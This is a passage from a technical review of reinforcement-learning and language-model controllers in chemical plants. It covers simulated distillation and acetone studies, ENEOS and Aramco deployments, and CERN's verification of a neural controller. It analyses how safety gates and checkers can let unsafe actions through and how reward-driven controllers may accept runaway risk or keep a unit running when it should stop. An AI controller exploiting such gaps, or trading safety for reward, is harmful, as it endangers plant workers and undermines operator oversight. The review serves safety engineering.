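In other studies, the software has a different role. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes an early system that combines plant knowledge, simulation and reinforcement learning to write procedures for human operators. *Intelligent steam turbine start-up control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the steam temperature as a turbine warms up. It compares the heating curves with those from a conventional search method and reports a faster startup with safe operation.

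*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps the operating recipe and uses software to tune it, so engineers can presumably read the result before using it. The study counts constraint violations and selects the controller with the lowest percentage of them, but at least one comparison still showed more violations than the baseline.

### Language models as supervisors

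A language model is too slow and unpredictable to move valves second by second, so most designs have it choose targets for conventional controls. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested this on a standard simulated distillation column with 40 stages. Every five minutes the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed new purity targets for the top and bottom products. The test resembles a grade change more than a startup, because the column was already running when it was moved to new targets.

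A separate program called the gate checked every proposal. It copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and tested the result against nine limits on purity, liquid inventory, flows and valves. If the copy broke a limit, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

Rosenthal compared the language model with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans the next moves using a model of the plant. Under the conditions that suited the language model best, its accumulated error in reaching new targets was at most 36% of the conventional controller's. When holding a target against disturbances, its error was about ten times the conventional controller's. This difference is useful to anyone considering such a controller for transitions only, although it comes from one column and depends partly on the model used.

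In some runs the language model moved away from the required purity and did not return to it. The gate limited the damage but did not bring the column back to specification. Adding one line to the prompt cut the affected runs from six in ten to none.

In the main statistical test, the gate intervened 590 times. In 534 cases the required purity equaled a safety limit, so even good control could reach that limit. Kuraray had made a similar mistake by setting its safe operating limit at the relief pressure. Rosenthal also counts 318 harmful proposals that the gate corrected, so some of these presumably overlap with the 534 cases.

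The gate forecast the column's behaviour with the same equations that simulated the column, an advantage it could not have in a real plant. Its forecast was also too short to catch a hazard as slow as Superior's four-hour air leak, unless it started from a good estimate of the oxygen already there.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a design closer to the mode-by-mode limits in the column specification. It gives each plant state its own operating envelope and asks a language model for actions to move the plant from its current state to the desired one. A simulation tests each action, and a checker rejects those that break a limit. Another agent then rewrites the request to explain the violation, and the model tries again. Retrying is sensible if the checker is sound, but each retry is also another chance for an unsafe action to pass through a gap in the checks.

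The largest of these simulated plants makes acetone. *OperAItor* (2026) simulates it with 113 variables, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, and uses language models to handle faults. The language models cut the number of fault scenarios that ended in a plant stop from 18 to between five and eight, and saved $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 that the faults would have cost. The models were small, such as GPT-5 nano, and much stronger ones are now available.

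These agents did not perform startups, but each stop they prevented also avoided a restart, so software could reduce startup accidents this way. However, a controller judged on lost production may keep a unit running when it should stop, as ExxonMobil's managers did at Torrance. Independent safety functions limit that danger if they cover the fault in question.

How the software sends its commands also matters. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a framework for supporting procedures in digital nuclear control rooms, describes a power reduction and shutdown as mouse clicks at fixed screen coordinates. Software that replayed clicks by position could open the wrong valve if the screen scrolled, as the engineer at Monaca did. A command addressed to the valve's tag would not depend on the screen.

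### Controllers in working plants

The longest-running deployment is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa now adjusts both valves. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the controller has been in use for more than four years.

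Yokogawa (2022) announced the first continuous run, which lasted 35 days. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over during the run and that the column made no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) adds that the controller kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control.

The companies say that the controller has worked "through" regular shutdowns, but their evidence concerns how it performed once the column was running again. The first run ended on February 21, 2022, the plant then shut down for maintenance, and according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version of the controller began work in April. People or conventional controls presumably handled that shutdown and restart. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same version remained usable after changes to the plant during a maintenance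 shutdown, though this may have been a later shutdown.

Rule-based limits constrain the controller, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control at any time. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether to switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The companies do not say when operators must take over.

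A separate system at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, controls more equipment. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reported that it began with a two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit. Continuous operation there started in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A year later the companies extended the system to the crude oil distillation unit.

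| Unit | What the AI adjusts | In use since | Changes it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene purification, Yokkaichi | 2 valves | January 2022, with a break for maintenance | Weather, feed composition |
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki | 9 valves | January 2023 | Throughput |
| Crude distillation, Kawasaki | 13 valves | January 2024 | Change of crude, throughput |
| Acid gas removal, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Not stated | Announced October 2025 | Ambient conditions |

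The crude distillation unit is the only unit in the table for which a company mentions a switch. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) says that the system monitors 24 operating factors and stabilizes the fluctuations that follow a change of crude. The announcement reports better stability and efficiency than manual operation but gives no count of switches or deviations. It also does not say that the AI chooses the tank or opens the valves from it. If people still do this, they could still line up the valves wrongly. The 2023 and 2024 announcements do not mention startup, shutdown or when operators take over.

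In the newest deployment, several learning controllers run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Yokogawa's announcement does not mention startup.

### What CERN has checked

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried to verify a neural network that would control cooling towers for its Large Hadron Collider. Each tower can run with its fan on (ventilation), with water falling through it and the fan off (showering), or with the water bypassing it. Model predictive control can choose the mode and fan speed, but it needs more computing power than a typical programmable logic controller has, so CERN trained a small network with four hidden layers of eight neurons each to imitate it.

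*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checked six properties of a preliminary version. The times in the table are for PLCverif, CERN's model-checking tool, and the first two are averages over several checks.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of temperatures selects each mode | Inputs found | 82 minutes |
| Some set of temperatures gives each range of fan speed | Inputs found | 103 minutes |
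| In ventilation, the fan runs at 60% to 100% | Violated | 41 minutes |
| If every temperature rises, ventilation stays on | Violated | 2 minutes |
| The mode calculation never overflows | No violation found | 11 seconds |
| A slight change in temperature leaves the mode the same | Violated | 59 minutes |

The fan rule violation was a real fault, which the team reproduced in the manufacturer's simulator for the industrial computer. Violations of the last rule are less serious, since any controller that chooses between modes must switch between them at some point.

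The specialized neural-network verifier nnenum took less than a second per property but could not check properties that involved both the mode and the fan speed. Z3, a general logic solver, was usually faster than PLCverif but could not express the overflow property. Because the network had only three temperature inputs, the team could also test all 273,921 input combinations, which took 288 seconds.

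That last method would take too long if much memory were added to the network's inputs. The column specification has three remembered quantities: whether the outlet has been flushed, a timer of 0 to 10 whole minutes, and an inventory of 0 to 20 m³ in steps of 0.1. Adding them would multiply the number of combinations by 4,422, and the test would take nearly 15 days.

None of the six properties covers startup, shutdown or the path from one mode to another. The first shows only that the network can select each mode, not that the towers can reach that mode safely. The last compares consecutive control cycles but does not check the order in which valves and fans respond.

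Fink, Adiego and colleagues explain in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that a static check covers only the network's output for a given input, while a check of the feedback loop must also track how the plant responds at each step. The best static tools can handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons of a common type. Methods for feedback loops usually cover a limited number of steps or require a mathematical certificate that is hard to construct. Model checking can express the richest rules but scales worst to large networks.

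Fink and colleagues also point out that the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems does not yet cover neural networks, which is another reason to keep the interlocks separate from the controller.

CERN has also studied a transition, but with its conventional controller. Schofield, Peljo and colleagues connected the real control computer to a simulated cooling plant to test whether the controller could handle the sudden shutdown of a heat-recovery system. Engineers could test a learned controller the same way.

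### Why transitions are hard to learn

Learning from records works best when there are many. Durkin and colleagues argue that grade changes suit this approach because operators watch them closely and intervene often, which produces rich data. Startups of large continuous units are much rarer than grade changes. Their simulated dataset contains 100 startups, and a unit that starts up once every four years would take 400 years to produce that many.

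A controller may also learn operators' mistakes from the records. Software that imitated the Texas City crews, for example, would have learned to overfill the tower. Reinforcement learning can do better than imitation because it learns to choose the actions that earned more reward. But offline reinforcement learning tends to overestimate the value of actions that are not in the records. Durkin and colleagues used a method that avoids evaluating such actions during training, but it can only combine good decisions that are already in the records.

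A simulator can supply the missing startups, but models are least reliable when flows begin, phases change and equipment fills. Durkin and colleagues say that accurate dynamic models are too expensive for most processes, so they prefer real records. Their own reactor model keeps the volume of liquid constant, so training a controller on it can't include an overfill.

A controller penalized for a runaway may still risk one to reach its target sooner. The reward gives up to 10 points for each half hour on target, so reaching the target five hours sooner earns up to 100 points more. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a controller that maximized its average score would accept up to a 10% chance of a runaway to gain those five hours. If it also lost all its later points after a runaway, up to about 2,000, it would still accept a risk of about 3%. A larger penalty would reduce the risk it accepts,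 but not to zero.

Delay weakens the penalty further, because the learning method multiplies future rewards by 0.9 for every half hour of waiting. A runaway ten hours away therefore counts as only about 122 points. This is a poor fit for startups, where an early mistake may take hours to cause harm.

The software's training data may also contain no startup that incurs the penalty. If one startup in 1,000 ends in a runaway, 100 startup records have a 90% chance of containing no runaways. Some methods replace the penalty with a constraint, but Durkin and colleagues note that a common method satisfies the constraint only "in expectation", meaning on average. The average can then meet the constraint even if one startup is dangerous. The rules in the column specification apply to each startup, so they need a monitor or a proof outside the reward.

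### The case for software over infrequent practice

Human operators also have few examples to learn from. An operator on a unit that starts up every four years would see seven or eight startups in a 30-year career, and fewer from the control desk. Superior's board operator had never shut down that cracker before. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites the falling number of experienced operators as a reason for developing the company's system. Engineers can train software on thousands of simulated startups, including ones with stuck valves and failed pumps.

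Results from the simulated reactor give this argument some support. The worst reinforcement-learning startup scored 72.7, while the conventional loops averaged 39.4. But operators can practise on a simulator too, and a fixed automated sequence is already consistent, so a learned controller should have to beat both. Durkin and colleagues instead compare theirs with randomly tuned control loops, and Rosenthal uses conventional controllers for a running column as baselines.

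A controller's consistency is a weakness if the simulator is wrong, because the same error will recur at every startup. If 100 simulated runs produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Running 30,000 is easy and, if none failed, would lower that limit to about one in 10,000, but only for the simulated plant.

ENEOS Materials gathered its evidence on the real column. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that is about 17,500 decisions. Six months on a unit that starts up every four years would most likely include no startups. A company with 20 similar units could expect about five startups a year, and could have the software advise the crews at each one before giving it control.
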